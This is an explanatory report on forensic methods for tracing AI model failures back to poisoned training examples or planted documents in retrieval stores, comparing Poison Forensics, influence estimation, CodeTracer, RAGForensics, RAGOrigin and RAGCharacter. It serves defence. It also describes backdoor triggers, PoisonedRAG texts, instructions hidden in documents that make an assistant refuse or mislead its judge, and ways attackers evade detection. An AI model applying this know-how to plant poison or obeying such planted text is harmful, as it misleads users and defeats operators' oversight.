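| A retrieved page | Outdated page | Planted page |
| A model version | Software or prompt change | Poison in the latest data refresh |

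Reports are also a biased sample of failures. A customer who reaches a stranger instead of the bank will probably complain, but a programmer who accepts insecure code may never notice. A cluster of reports from one country may mean only that the complaint form is easier to find there. People can also fabricate reports, and Gao and colleagues suggest a short human review to screen these out. Running the reported question again is a good start, although the failure may not recur if it depends on the date or on a document since removed.

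If the fresh test confirms a feature, the investigator can search the training data for it. Searching 40,000 documents for one word takes seconds and might turn up 250 in which the word always comes just before the same wrong phone number. These would be the obvious candidates for a removal test. If the search finds nothing, the failure may come from older data, a change to the model's weights, or a natural trigger.

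## Can a failure be traced to the training examples that caused it?

An investigator can search 40,000 documents for a suspicious word only after identifying the word. Clean-label poison may have nothing visible in common with the failing input, and a model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code gave harmful answers about other subjects. A retrieval system's log may show the few documents behind an answer, but any training example may have contributed to a trained model's answer. Researchers have therefore developed methods that start from one recorded failure and estimate which training examples it depended on.

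Removing training examples one at a time, and retraining the model each time to see whether the failure disappears, would probably find nothing. It would also mean training 50,000 models for a dataset of 50,000 examples. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained models on random subsets of a poisoned version of CIFAR-10. Leaving out up to half of the data had no effect on how strongly the models favoured the planted wrong answer. The remaining poisoned examples were enough to produce the same effect, so no single one made a difference, and an investigator has to find the whole group.

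### Poison Forensics

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, look for the group by ruling out innocent data. The investigator needs the failing input, the wrong label, the model and all of its training data. The method has five steps:

1. For each training example, calculate how the model's parameters would shift if the model unlearned it, meaning that it gave every label an equal probability for that example. The result is a list of numbers called a gradient. Examples that affect the model in similar ways have similar gradients.
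2. Split the examples into two clusters by their gradients, using a fast version of k-means.
3. Unlearn one cluster. To do this, fine-tune the model to give equal probabilities on that cluster while it keeps training on the original labels of all the other data.
4. Give the altered model the failing input. If it is at least as confident in the wrong label as before, treat the cluster as innocent and set it aside. Otherwise, try the other cluster.
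5. Split the remaining examples again, and repeat until there is no innocent cluster left to set aside.

The examples left at the end are the suspected poison. The condition in the fourth step is

ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

Here xₐ is the failing input, yₐ is the wrong label, F is the original model and F⁻ is the model after unlearning. The loss ℓ is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the wrong label, so a lower loss means more confidence in the wrong answer.

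In one experiment, Shan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model with a yellow square as the trigger. Before unlearning, the model's average loss on the failures was 0.09, or about 91% confidence in the wrong label. Unlearning an innocent cluster of training data reduced the loss to 0.02, or 98% confidence, because poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91, or 0.1% confidence, a gap large enough to identify the poisoned cluster easily.

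The team tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 failures for each. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poison, was at least 98.4%. Recall, the share of the poison that the method flagged, was at least 96.8%. Poison made up 10% of the data in the four tasks where the attacker changed labels, and between 0.01% and 1% in the five clean-label tasks. In the yellow-square experiment, the method found about 4,945 of 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 clean ones. Tracing a failure took between two minutes and three and a half hours on a machine with one graphics processor.

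The poisoned examples the method missed seem to have had little effect. One attack used photographs of people wearing glasses as the trigger, and the method missed about 3% of the poisoned photographs. When the researchers repeated the attack without the missed photographs, its success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned photographs.

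Grouping examples by their effect on the parameters also worked better than grouping them by activations. On a malware classifier, the spectral signatures described earlier found 15.1% of the poison with 2.1% precision, while Poison Forensics found 98.2% with 99.2% precision. The team also tried to defeat its own method by making poisoned examples affect the model more like clean ones. This weakened the attack, because poison has to push the model towards the wrong label to work. In a face-recognition model, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the method's precision only fell to 95.9%.

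### Testing whether a failure is poisoning at all

Shan and colleagues suggest using the first round of their tracing method to check whether poisoning caused the failure. The investigator splits the full training set into two clusters and unlearns each in turn, starting from the original model both times. If the loss on the wrong answer rises both times, neither cluster is ruled out as a cause, and the investigator classifies the failure as non-poison and stops. If unlearning one cluster leaves the failure as strong as before, the investigator treats the failure as poisoning and continues tracing.

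The reasoning is that an ordinary mistake depends on the exact position of the model's boundary between labels. All of the training data shaped that boundary, so unlearning any large part of the data should change the mistake. A planted mistake depends mainly on the poisoned examples, so it should remain after the model unlearns a large cluster of clean data.

For each of five datasets, the researchers ran the test on 100 ordinary misclassifications and 100 inputs from each of four run-time attacks. It correctly classified all 500 ordinary errors and all 2,000 attack inputs as non-poison. But 500 ordinary errors without a false alarm can't rule out a small false-alarm rate, which would matter if poisoning is rare.

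A more serious gap is that the ordinary errors were a random sample of each model's mistakes, and none was chosen because a bad batch of honest data had caused it. In the earlier example, an annotator labelled 300 wolves as dogs, and the trained model then calls a new wolf a dog. Unlearning a cluster that contains none of the 300 photographs would probably leave this failure as strong as before, so the test would classify it as poisoning. Later rounds would then narrow the suspects down to the 300 photographs. Those photographs did cause the failure, but it would be wrong to infer that the annotator meant harm.

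The test checks whether a failure depends on a small, distinct group of examples or on the data as a whole. Poison forms such a group, but so might a faulty delivery from a data supplier or 500 copies of a misprinted page. Shan and colleagues do not cover how to robustly recognize failures that poison didn't cause. A lab could study this by mislabelling some batches the way a careless annotator would and counting how often the test classifies the resulting failures as poisoning.

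The test can also miss an attack if poison ends up in both clusters. Unlearning either cluster may then weaken the failure, which would lead the investigator to dismiss it as an ordinary error. All the attacks in these experiments aimed at a chosen wrong label, so the experiments don't show what result the test would give for indiscriminate poisoning.

A non-poison result is therefore more informative than a poison result. It is evidence against both planted examples and a batch of data that was bad by accident, and it makes undertraining or a crafted input more likely. After a poison result, the investigator still has to decide whether the cause was an attack or an accident.

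### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much one training example contributed to an output, without retraining the model. The usual formula for neural networks dates from 2017. As Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, present it, the influence of training example zᵢ on an output z is

I(zᵢ, z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zᵢ)

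n is the number of training examples. The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the loss on the output changes with each parameter, and ∇L(zᵢ) measures the same for the training example. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters change. The result estimates how much higher the loss on the output would be if the developer had left the example out. A large positive value means the example supported the output.

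Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and learns the average of its training data. The data are 0, 0, 0 and 8, so θ is 2. An investigator wants to know which examples pulled the model towards 8. If the loss is ½(θ − x)², the gradient is θ − x and H is 1. The gradient is −6 for an output of 8, −6 for the training example 8, and 2 for each zero. The influence of the 8 is ¼ × (−6) × (−6) = 9, and the influence of each zero is ¼ × (−6) × 2 = −3. The formula identifies the 8 but underestimates its effect, since leaving it out would raise the loss on an output of 8 by 14, from 18 to 32. The estimate is off because the formula is designed for small changes, and removing one of four examples is a large one.

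The derivation assumes that the loss curves upwards everywhere and that training has reached its lowest point, which is rarely true of a neural network. H also has a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters, so researchers have to approximate it. When Shan and colleagues tried influence functions on the yellow-square attack, both precision and recall were below 69%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

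### Attacked inputs have unusually many influential examples

Hammoudeh and Lowd found another reason influence estimates miss poison. They trained a model to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The model then labelled every new handwritten zero "aeroplane", whereas a model trained without the added zeros split them almost evenly between the two labels. The 150 zeros were clearly responsible, yet none of the four standard estimators consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples.

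This happened because the model had learned the zeros too well. Once a model predicts an example's label confidently, its loss on that example is tiny, and so is the gradient. The standard formulas multiply by this gradient, so their estimate of the example's influence is close to zero. Models often learn poisoned examples quickly and confidently, so this error tends to hide the examples an investigator is looking for.

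Hammoudeh and Lowd's solution is to divide each gradient by its length, which keeps its direction and ignores its size. They also add up the results from several checkpoints saved during training:

GAS(zᵢ, z) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) cos(∇L(zᵢ), ∇L(z))

GAS stands for gradient aggregated similarity. The sum runs over the checkpoints t, ηₜ is the training step size at each checkpoint, and b is the number of examples per step. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After this correction, the five top-ranked examples were consistently handwritten zeros.

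With better estimates, the researchers could also look for attacked inputs. An ordinary input usually has many weakly influential training examples and very few strong ones, while an attacked input has an unusually large group of strong ones because the attacker needed them to change the answer. The detector gives each training example the score (v − median)/Q, where v is its influence on the input and Q is a measure of the spread of all the influences that a few extreme values hardly affect. It then ranks inputs by, say, their tenth-highest score, which a group of 50 very influential examples can raise but a single one can't.

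One test used a 125-million-parameter language model that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive. Attackers had added 50 poisoned sentences to its 67,349 clean training sentences. The detector ranked the attacked inputs almost perfectly. The researchers then repeatedly removed the most influential training examples and retrained the model until the failure disappeared. This removed 99.6% of the poisoned sentences and 0.02% of the clean ones, about 13 sentences. In a speech-recognition test, the same process, starting from one failing recording, cut a backdoor's success rate on all recordings from 100% to 4.7%.

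A lab could use this ranking to screen logged inputs before anyone complains. But some input will always rank first, even if nobody has attacked the model, so the lab needs to know what scores are normal for that model. Failures caused by bad training data that nobody planted, such as the 300 wolf photographs, could also rank highly.

Hammoudeh and Lowd expect the method to have trouble detecting an attack with fewer than ten poisoned examples if the detector uses the tenth-highest score. They also expect trouble when poison makes up around 10% of the data, because the poisoned examples may be too common to stand out. Shan and colleagues' method did well at that level, so an investigator who doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned might try both methods.

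### Curing a failure without identifying its cause

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, look at how influence changes when the investigator alters the failing input. They give the failing image a random label and also blur it, rotate it or change its colours. These changes break the link between the poison and the failure. For each training example i and each alteration gⱼ, they calculate

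Δ(i, j) = Infl(zᵢ, gⱼ(z)) − Infl(zᵢ, z)

A poisoned example loses influence under nearly every alteration, while clean examples show no consistent pattern. The method flags any example whose influence falls by more than a set amount under nearly all of the alterations.

The team tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels. After they retrained a small image model without the flagged examples, the attack's success rate was below 5% in all six cases, and the model stayed almost as accurate as before. The best competing methods succeeded in three of the six.

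However, only 2.1% to 37.3% of the flagged examples were poisoned. In one test with 125 poisoned images among 50,000, the method flagged all 125, along with about 4,200 clean ones. A lab that only wants a working model may be willing to discard the extra images, but an investigator tracing the poison's source would have a list that was 97% clean images, perhaps from hundreds of contributors. If removing a set of examples ends a failure, that shows the set contained enough of the cause, but not that every example in it contributed.

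Another experiment illustrates how hard it is to narrow down a cause. In the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, the method flagged only 19.4% of the poison, about 97 of 500 images, but retraining without the flagged images ended the attack. When the team instead removed the other 80.6%, the attack still worked every time. Li and colleagues conclude that the 97 images accounted for nearly all of the effect.

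The second result shows that the other 403 images were unnecessary. The first is weaker evidence, because the flagged set also included about 2,800 clean images, and removing those may have helped to end the attack. Testing this would require retraining a model with only the 97 images removed. An investigator should run the same kind of control, and should also remove an equally large random set to check that retraining alone doesn't fix the failure. Since retraining involves chance, each version needs several runs.

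Li and colleagues also tried starting from a known poisoned training image instead of a failing input, but this found only 8.4% of the Witches' Brew poison in CIFAR-10, and the attack still worked. In a separate test on larger photographs with a patch as the trigger, combining failing inputs raised the share of flagged examples that were poisoned from 49% with one input to 67% with five. Going from five to ten made little difference. The clusters of failure reports described earlier could supply these inputs, provided that the reports in a cluster have the same cause.

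### Training on random subsets

Lin and colleagues treat the search for a cause as a randomised experiment. They assign training examples to models at random, much as a drug trial assigns patients to treatment at random so that other differences between the groups tend to even out. They choose an inclusion probability, include each example with that probability, train a model on the selected examples and record how strongly it favours the wrong answer. They repeat this many times with different probabilities.

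The average marginal effect (AME) of example n is

AME = E[U(S + {n}) − U(S)]

S is a random subset without the example, U is the score that a model trained on a given subset gives to the wrong answer, and E is the average over many subsets. For a fixed inclusion probability, the AME equals the average score of models trained with the example minus the average score of models trained without it.

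The subsets need to vary in size because a single example makes a difference only at intermediate sizes. The poison works with or without that example when most of the data is present, and fails either way when very little is. In Lin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the intermediate range was roughly 10% to 50% of the data.

If only k of the N training examples matter, the number of models needed is proportional to k log N. The calculation uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most effects to zero and keeps the few that best explain the scores. Going from 50,000 to 50 million examples with the same number of poisoned examples would require only about 64% more models, though each would take far more computation to train. Doubling the number of poisoned examples would double the number of models.

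Lin and colleagues' method can also measure the effect of whole sources, such as all the data from one contributor, website or time period. Suppose a lab buys data from 30 suppliers and trains 200 small models, each on a random selection of suppliers. If the wrong answer gets an average score of 0.8 from models trained with supplier 12's data and 0.1 from models trained without it, something in that supplier's data is probably responsible. The lab can then repeat the experiment with the supplier's individual files. The result would point to the delivery that contained the cause, but it wouldn't show whether anyone put it there deliberately.

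### CodeTracer

All of these methods need either the model's gradients or many rounds of training. Gao and colleagues assume that a company offering a code-completion model has kept neither gradients nor any record of how the attack worked. Their method, CodeTracer, uses only the fine-tuning data and one reported failure, consisting of the programmer's code and the model's bad completion. It has three steps:

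1. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 by default, writes a "fingerprint" of the bad completion. This describes the unsafe behaviour, lists ways to disguise it and includes the unsafe code itself.
2. The program splits each training file into functions, compares them with the unsafe code using embeddings, and keeps the 500 files that contain the closest matches.
3. The language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it has the same unsafe behaviour.

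Comparing functions separately makes it harder to hide a few bad lines in a long file. In one test, the bad code loaded a web-template library under a false name and used it unsafely. The fingerprint describes this behaviour in general terms, so the language model can recognise it in a file that disguises the library's name differently.

Gao and colleagues' tests covered eight attacks on three kinds of insecure code. CodeTracer's miss rate, the share of poisoned files it failed to flag, was at most 0.03, compared with 0.17 to 0.89 for Poison Forensics. Shan and colleagues designed Poison Forensics for classifiers, where it worked even when only 0.01% of the data was poisoned. Gao and colleagues attribute its poor results on code to the similarity between poisoned and clean code, which also caused ordinary clustering to fail. High accuracy on image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that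 a method will work on models that write code.

When there were only about 20 poisoned files to find, most of the files CodeTracer flagged were clean, even though its false-positive rate was close to zero. In one setting, it wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files, a false-positive rate of 0.0005, which rounds to 0.00. Those 40 made up about two thirds of the roughly 60 files it flagged. In the other settings with 20 poisoned files, it flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, which made up between 56% and 78% of all flagged files.

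Some of those files may contain the same unsafe code, written in good faith. One of the three kinds of insecure code turns off the check that a website is genuine, and honest programmers sometimes do this to get a program working. CodeTracer looks for files that resemble the failure but doesn't measure whether a file influenced the model. The evidence for influence comes from a test in which Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files. The attacks then succeeded at most 3% of the time, so the cause was among those files.

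The method also assumes that an attack occurred. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that bad completions can have other causes, such as unbalanced data, but they study only those caused by backdoors. Suppose a model turns off the website check because thousands of honest programmers did so in its training data. CodeTracer would probably flag some of their files as "backdoored", so an investigator should read that label as "contains similar unsafe code".

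When the training data contained several attacks and only one had caused the failure, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the files responsible. Its miss rate also stayed low against attackers who knew how it worked. It was 5% when they padded the malicious functions with unrelated code, and 2% when they used comments to tell the language model to ignore the code.

### How far the methods reach

The largest tests in these papers are small compared with the pretraining of a leading language model. Even Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 155 million documents, by the estimate given earlier.

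| Method | Largest training set tested | Main cost as the data grow |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Forensics | 2.6 million face images | A gradient for every example, and fine-tuning on the full dataset to test each cluster |
| Hammoudeh and Lowd | 67,349 sentences | A gradient for every example at every checkpoint |
| Δ-Influence | 50,000 images | Influence estimates for every example under every alteration, then retraining |
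| CodeTracer | 8 million code files | An embedding for every function |

Most of the computation in training goes into calculating gradients, so calculating them for every document at one checkpoint takes roughly as much computation as training on every document once. If a language model was pretrained on each document only once, using five checkpoints would take about five times as much computation as the original training. A lab can reduce the computation with approximations or by using only some of the parameters. Shan and colleagues used 1% of the last layer's weights for their largest models, with no visible loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Their models only assigned labels, though, and the shortcut might lose more information in a model that writes long answers.

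CodeTracer's approach is easier to scale up because it doesn't need gradients. With 8 million clean files and the number of poisoned files unchanged, its miss rate was still at most 0.02. The false-positive rate again rounds to 0.00, but with so many clean files, even a rate that low can mean many false alarms. If the program still kept 500 candidates, it could have flagged up to about 480 innocent files. All of this was fine-tuning data, and Gao and colleagues assume that the pretrained model was clean. A search by resemblance would also fail if the cause didn't look like the failure, as in Betley and colleagues' experiment.

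A lab should therefore first find out which stage of training introduced the failure, by testing saved copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning. If the failure began in fine-tuning, the dataset may be small enough for several of these methods. If it began in pretraining, the lab can search for documents that resemble the failure or contain a suspected trigger, and run the tests that need the most computation only on those documents.

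Testing even a shortlist of suspect documents is hard if it means retraining a very large model. Small models may be enough for this test, at least for simple backdoors, because Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant one at every model size they tried. A lab could train two small models, one with the suspect documents and one without. If only the first fails, the documents can cause this kind of failure. Something else may still have caused it in the large model, which also trained on everything left off the shortlist.

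## Can a wrong answer be traced to a planted document?

Failures in a retrieval system are easier to investigate than failures in a trained model because fewer documents could have caused them. When the bank's assistant gives out a wrong phone number, its prompt may have contained only five pages, and the engineers can run the removal test on any of them without retraining the model. The test doesn't require the model's weights or gradients either, so a company that rents its language model can do the whole investigation by sending queries.

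But a document in the prompt didn't necessarily cause the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a 2026 evaluation of two commercial systems, found 64 wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai and 70 from a system built on Gemini, out of 3,000 each, in tests with no reported attack. Of those wrong answers, 98% and 100%, respectively, came with retrieved sources. Usually the sources didn't settle the question and the model answered anyway.

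### Judging the documents one at a time

In a typical attack on a retrieval store, called PoisonedRAG, the attacker writes several texts that support a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. The simplest version puts the question itself at the start of each text so that the search component ranks it highly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a method called RAGForensics to find such texts after a user reports a wrong answer:

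1. Search the store with the user's question and take the top-ranked documents (five in the experiments).
2. Give a language model the question, the reported wrong answer and one document. Ask whether the document tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Do this for each document.
3. Remove every document that gets a "yes" and search again, so that lower-ranked documents move up.
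4. Stop once five documents have received a "no".

The repeated searches are necessary because an attacker may plant more documents than one search returns. The method worked about equally well with five or 40 planted texts per question.

The team tested three attacks on three sets of questions, with stores of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, and collected 50 failures for each combination. RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. Asking the assistant which documents it had used worked less well, missing 17% to 33% of the PoisonedRAG texts. A version of Poison Forensics, the method for tracing training data, missed 30% to 63% of them.

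In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran RAGForensics with small open models as judges. RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% of the attacks in these runs, so it is somewhat less accurate with a small judge.

In these experiments the attackers made up the wrong answers, so legitimate documents rarely supported them. The bank's case is harder because one of its own old pages may contain the wrong number without anyone having tampered with it. The judge would answer "yes" for that page too. It is prompted to check only whether the page leads to the reported answer, so, as with CodeTracer, the label "poisoned" doesn't establish that there was an attack.

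Agreement between documents is also weak evidence of planting. Chen and colleagues' method, TRACE, raises an alarm when the same influential words recur in several retrieved documents. Planted documents tend to agree with each other, but so do genuine documents about a well-known fact. TRACE raised false alarms on 13% of ordinary clean questions. On 17 questions for which at least three genuine documents supported the right answer, the false alarm rate was 39%.

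### Three explanations for one wrong phone number

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer may come from undertraining or from something false that the model learned. To identify such cases, they propose removing the flagged documents and checking whether the same wrong answer comes back. If it does, they conclude that an attack didn't cause the error. They don't measure how often this test is correct.

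Suppose the bank's engineers consider three explanations for the wrong number: a fraud ring planted a page, an honest page is out of date, or no page covers the subject and the model imprecisely reproduced a number from its training data. The innocent explanations are common. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which reviews more than 150 papers on failures of retrieval systems, attributes 12.7% of failures to missing content, 7.4% to outdated documents, and another 8.1% to models answering from their training instead of the retrieved text.

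The engineers ask the question 20 times with every document in place, run RAGForensics, and ask 20 more times without the flagged documents. The results might look like this:

| Actual cause | Flagged document | Wrong number before removal | Wrong number after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | The planted page | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Outdated page | The outdated page | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
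| No page on the subject | None | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The test distinguishes the gap in the store from the other two causes, but no removal test can tell the planted page from the outdated one. To do that, the engineers have to find out whether the number ever belonged to the bank.

Asking the question 20 times before removing any documents is a necessary control. If the model is guessing, the reported number might appear in only two of 20 answers even with all the documents in place, so its absence from a single answer after removal would not show that a removed document was its source.

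The test can also miss a real attack. After the team removed the texts that RAGForensics had flagged, the model still gave the planted answer for 6% to 12% of the questions in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and for none in the other two sets. Some planted texts may have remained, or the model may have reached the same wrong answer without them.

Even when the planted answer disappeared, the new answer was often wrong or missing. After removal, 40% to 84% of answers were correct, so the engineers should check whether the reported wrong answer has gone, not whether the right one has replaced it. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of correct answers to at least 96% by adding a correct text for each question and instructing the model to prefer it. This repair can work whatever caused the failure, so its success doesn't help diagnose the cause. The bank should save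 a copy of the store before making the repair.

### RAGOrigin

A planted document can contain instructions to the model as well as false claims, and those instructions can mislead the judge in RAGForensics. In a later paper by much of the same team, *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested RAGForensics on four such attacks: Jamming, BadRAG, Phantom and AgentPoison. All four were set up to make the assistant refuse to answer. On one set of questions, with GPT-4o as the assistant, RAGForensics missed 65% to 79% of the planted texts. On HotpotQA, with a smaller model as the assistant, it missed 54% to 87%.

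After the team removed the texts that RAGForensics flagged, these attacks still succeeded 55% to 97% of the time across five sets of questions. An investigator who relied on the repeat-query test would have dismissed most of them as ordinary model error. If the failure persists, the investigator may have removed the wrong documents.

The paper's own method, RAGOrigin, measures each document in several ways instead of asking a model for a verdict. It first decides how far down the ranking to look, since some planted texts may rank just below the documents the assistant received. It gives the assistant the ranked texts in batches of five, one batch at a time, and checks whether the wrong answer appears. It stops when half of the batches tested so far have failed to produce that answer. If only the first batch produces it, the search covers two batches, or 10 texts. If the first two do, the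 search covers at least 20 texts.

RAGOrigin then gives each text three scores:

- Retrieval similarity is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question, which is also what the search component uses to rank documents.
- Semantic relevance measures how well a small language model can predict the words of the question after reading the text. It helps to catch irrelevant texts that the search component ranked too highly.
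- Influence on the answer measures how probable the reported wrong answer becomes when the small model reads the text and the question.

The second and third scores are average log-probabilities. For the third, the formula is

GC = (1/m) Σ ln pⱼ

where the wrong answer has m tokens and pⱼ is the probability of token j, given the text, the question and the earlier tokens of the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the score is (−0.22 − 0.69)/2, or about −0.46. After an unrelated text, the probabilities might be 0.01 and 0.5, for a score of about −2.65.

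Because the three scores have different scales, the method converts each to standard deviations above or below the average for the texts being examined, then takes the mean of the three as the final score. A text that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on similarity, 1.2 on relevance and 1.8 on influence gets a final score of 1.5. K-means then splits the texts into two groups by final score, and the method labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

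Across nine attacks and five question sets, with 100 failures for each combination, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean texts. If each trace covers ten clean texts, a 3% rate means about one wrongly flagged text in every three traces. Tracing a failure took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in fees for the judging model.

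General tools for tracing an answer to its context did worse. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes one such tool, ContextCite, which identifies the parts of the input that support an output. In the RAGOrigin experiments, ContextCite missed 24% to 36% of the planted texts.

The clustering step is a problem for an investigator who doesn't yet know whether there was an attack. K-means splits even clean data, so RAGOrigin will normally label something as poisoned in a clean store, whereas RAGForensics can finish without flagging anything. RAGOrigin would probably also put the bank's outdated page in its higher group, because the page is about lost cards, matches the question closely and makes the wrong number more likely.

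### Deciding whether it was poisoning at all

Zhang and colleagues suggest a separate check for failures that no document caused, in which the investigator gives the model the question without any documents. If the model still produces the reported wrong answer, they attribute the failure to the model rather than the document store. They collected 100 wrong answers from each dataset without any attack, and the check identified 97% of them as not caused by poisoning.

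The paper gives no corresponding figure for real attacks, so it is unclear how often the check would wrongly clear a planted document. An attacker could evade the check by choosing an answer that the model already tends to give. For example, a fraud ring might take over a phone number that the bank had given up. The model may have learned that number from old web pages, and so give it with or without the planted page. The check could miss an outdated page with no malicious intent behind it for the same reason.

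The 97% also depends on which innocent failures the team collected. If most of them came from gaps in the model's knowledge, asking the model again without documents would usually reproduce them. An outdated page causes a different kind of innocent failure. If the model doesn't remember the old number, it won't give that number without the page, and the check will wrongly point to poisoning.

The check is more useful together with the repeat-query test. If the wrong number doesn't appear when the model has no documents, but still appears after the engineers remove the flagged ones, the cause is probably among the remaining documents. This comparison could have exposed the four attacks that RAGForensics missed, provided the model didn't give the same refusal without documents.

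Some documents cause a failure only in combination. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack that uses two texts. The first says that Tim Cook is Apple's chief executive in 2024 and Sam Altman in 2026, and that the current year is 2024. The second instructs the model to answer only for 2026. With the first text alone the model answers correctly, but with both it names Altman. Removing either text ends the failure, so an investigator who stops after removing one will leave the other in the store. RAGOrigin missed at most 2% of the texts in such pairs.

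### Finding the sentence responsible

A long help page may contain one bad sentence among fifty good ones. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method called RAGCharacter that looks for the exact words responsible for a wrong answer. It takes a recording of the original prompt, blanks out part of the text and runs the model again.

The program starts with the test that takes the least computation. It finds the highest-ranked passage that contains the wrong answer, blanks out those words and checks whether the failure stops. If the failure continues, the program blanks out whole passages one at a time, testing at most five, and picks the one whose removal weakens the failure most. It then tests up to five sentences in that passage and, if necessary, up to 12 shorter phrases. Finally, it keeps halving the best candidate as long as the failure does not return. If the model still gives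 a planted answer afterwards, the program starts another round, up to a total of three.

In Cui and Liu's example, a user asks for the capital of Australia and the assistant answers "Sydney". One retrieved passage correctly names Canberra, another says Sydney is the largest city but not the capital, and a third says the correct answer is Sydney. Two of the three passages contain "Sydney", so searching for the word isn't enough to find the cause. Blanking out each passage in turn identifies the third as the cause, and blanking out its sentences narrows the cause to "Australia's capital is Sydney".

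Replaying the recorded prompt with some text blanked out changes only that text. Removing a document from the store also lets another document take its place in the prompt. The wrong answer may then disappear because the new document happens to contain the right number, even if the removed document had no effect.

Cui and Liu tested five attacks and six language models on two sets of questions. They scored the overlap between the words the method identified and the words the attacker had planted, with 1 being a perfect match. The five attacks' average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on one set and from 0.69 to 0.96 on the other, where the retrieved passages were more varied. They also adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to pick out individual phrases. On four of the models, these versions averaged between 0.28 and 0.82, depending on the attack and the set of questions.

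An investigator can learn more from a page's exact wording than from its name. An old phone number could come from an attack or a forgotten update. A hidden instruction to give a certain number whenever someone asks about lost cards is much harder to explain innocently. A copy of the user's question at the top of a page is weaker evidence of an attack, because PoisonedRAG texts start that way but so do many FAQ pages.

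RAGCharacter has difficulty when the cause is spread over several passages. It also relies partly on finding the wrong answer in the text, so it works better on attacks that state that answer openly. Every failure that Cui and Liu scored matched a planted wrong answer, so they didn't measure how the method handles honest mistakes. It would probably identify an old phone number on an outdated page just as precisely.

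### What the system must record

An investigator can repeat a failure exactly only if the system saved enough information at the time. For each answer, the record should include:

- the user's exact question, the earlier conversation and any search query that the system derived from them
- the ranked documents with their identifiers and similarity scores, including some that fell just below the cut-off
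- the version of each document, with a saved copy of its text
- the complete prompt, including the system prompt and the order of the documents
- the versions of the language model, the search component and the index, with the sampling settings
- the answer and the time.

The ranked list alone doesn't show what text the model received. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes retrieval failures from packing failures, in which the needed evidence doesn't reach the final prompt. If the system retrieved a planted page but cut it for length, the page can't have caused that answer. If the system cut only part of the page, the missing part can't have caused it either, so the record needs the exact text in the prompt, not only the page's title.

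The model version matters because models differ greatly in how often they repeat planted text. On one set of questions, Cui and Liu found that a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model gave a planted answer 86% to 95% of the time, depending on the attack. GPT-5-mini did so only 3% to 6% of the time and usually declined to answer. If the bank changes its model between the failure and the investigation, the new model may not give the wrong number, even if every document is still in place. The engineers might then wrongly rule out a planted page that caused the original error.

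Saving all this for every question takes storage and means keeping customers' private conversations. A bank might keep complete records for a few weeks, and longer only for reported failures. It could not then replay a failure that a customer first reported after three months.

### When the tracing methods fail

All three methods need a specific wrong answer to look for. An attacker who only wants the assistant to be unreliable can plant texts that produce a different error each time, and neither RAGForensics nor RAGOrigin can trace such texts. An investigator who knows the right answer could still blank out each document in turn and count how often the assistant gets the question right. That would take more repeats, and a page that is confusing but not planted would also lower the count.

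The methods also assume that users report failures honestly. An attacker could claim that the assistant gave a harmful answer so that the operator removes a legitimate document, perhaps a competitor's product page. Zhang and colleagues call this a false-flag attack and recommend that a person check reports before anyone deletes anything. A log of past answers would expose a made-up report, but it wouldn't help if the reporter had found a question that really does produce a bad answer from a legitimate page.

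Wrong answers are harder to trace when an assistant searches in several steps than when it searches once. A bad document in the first step can change the next search query, so the final answer may rest on a legitimate document found through a misdirected query. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) inserted stale, false, irrelevant or empty evidence at a known step, let Claude Haiku 4.5 continue, and tested methods for identifying that step. When the fault was in the second or third step, the methods identified it in at most 48% of failures, even though the best method had been given the correct final answer. In another experiment, they altered a single fact in an otherwise relevant document at the second step, and the best method was right 59% of the time. Each figure comes from only 21 to 51 failures, but the results suggest that operators should log every search,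 not only the last one.

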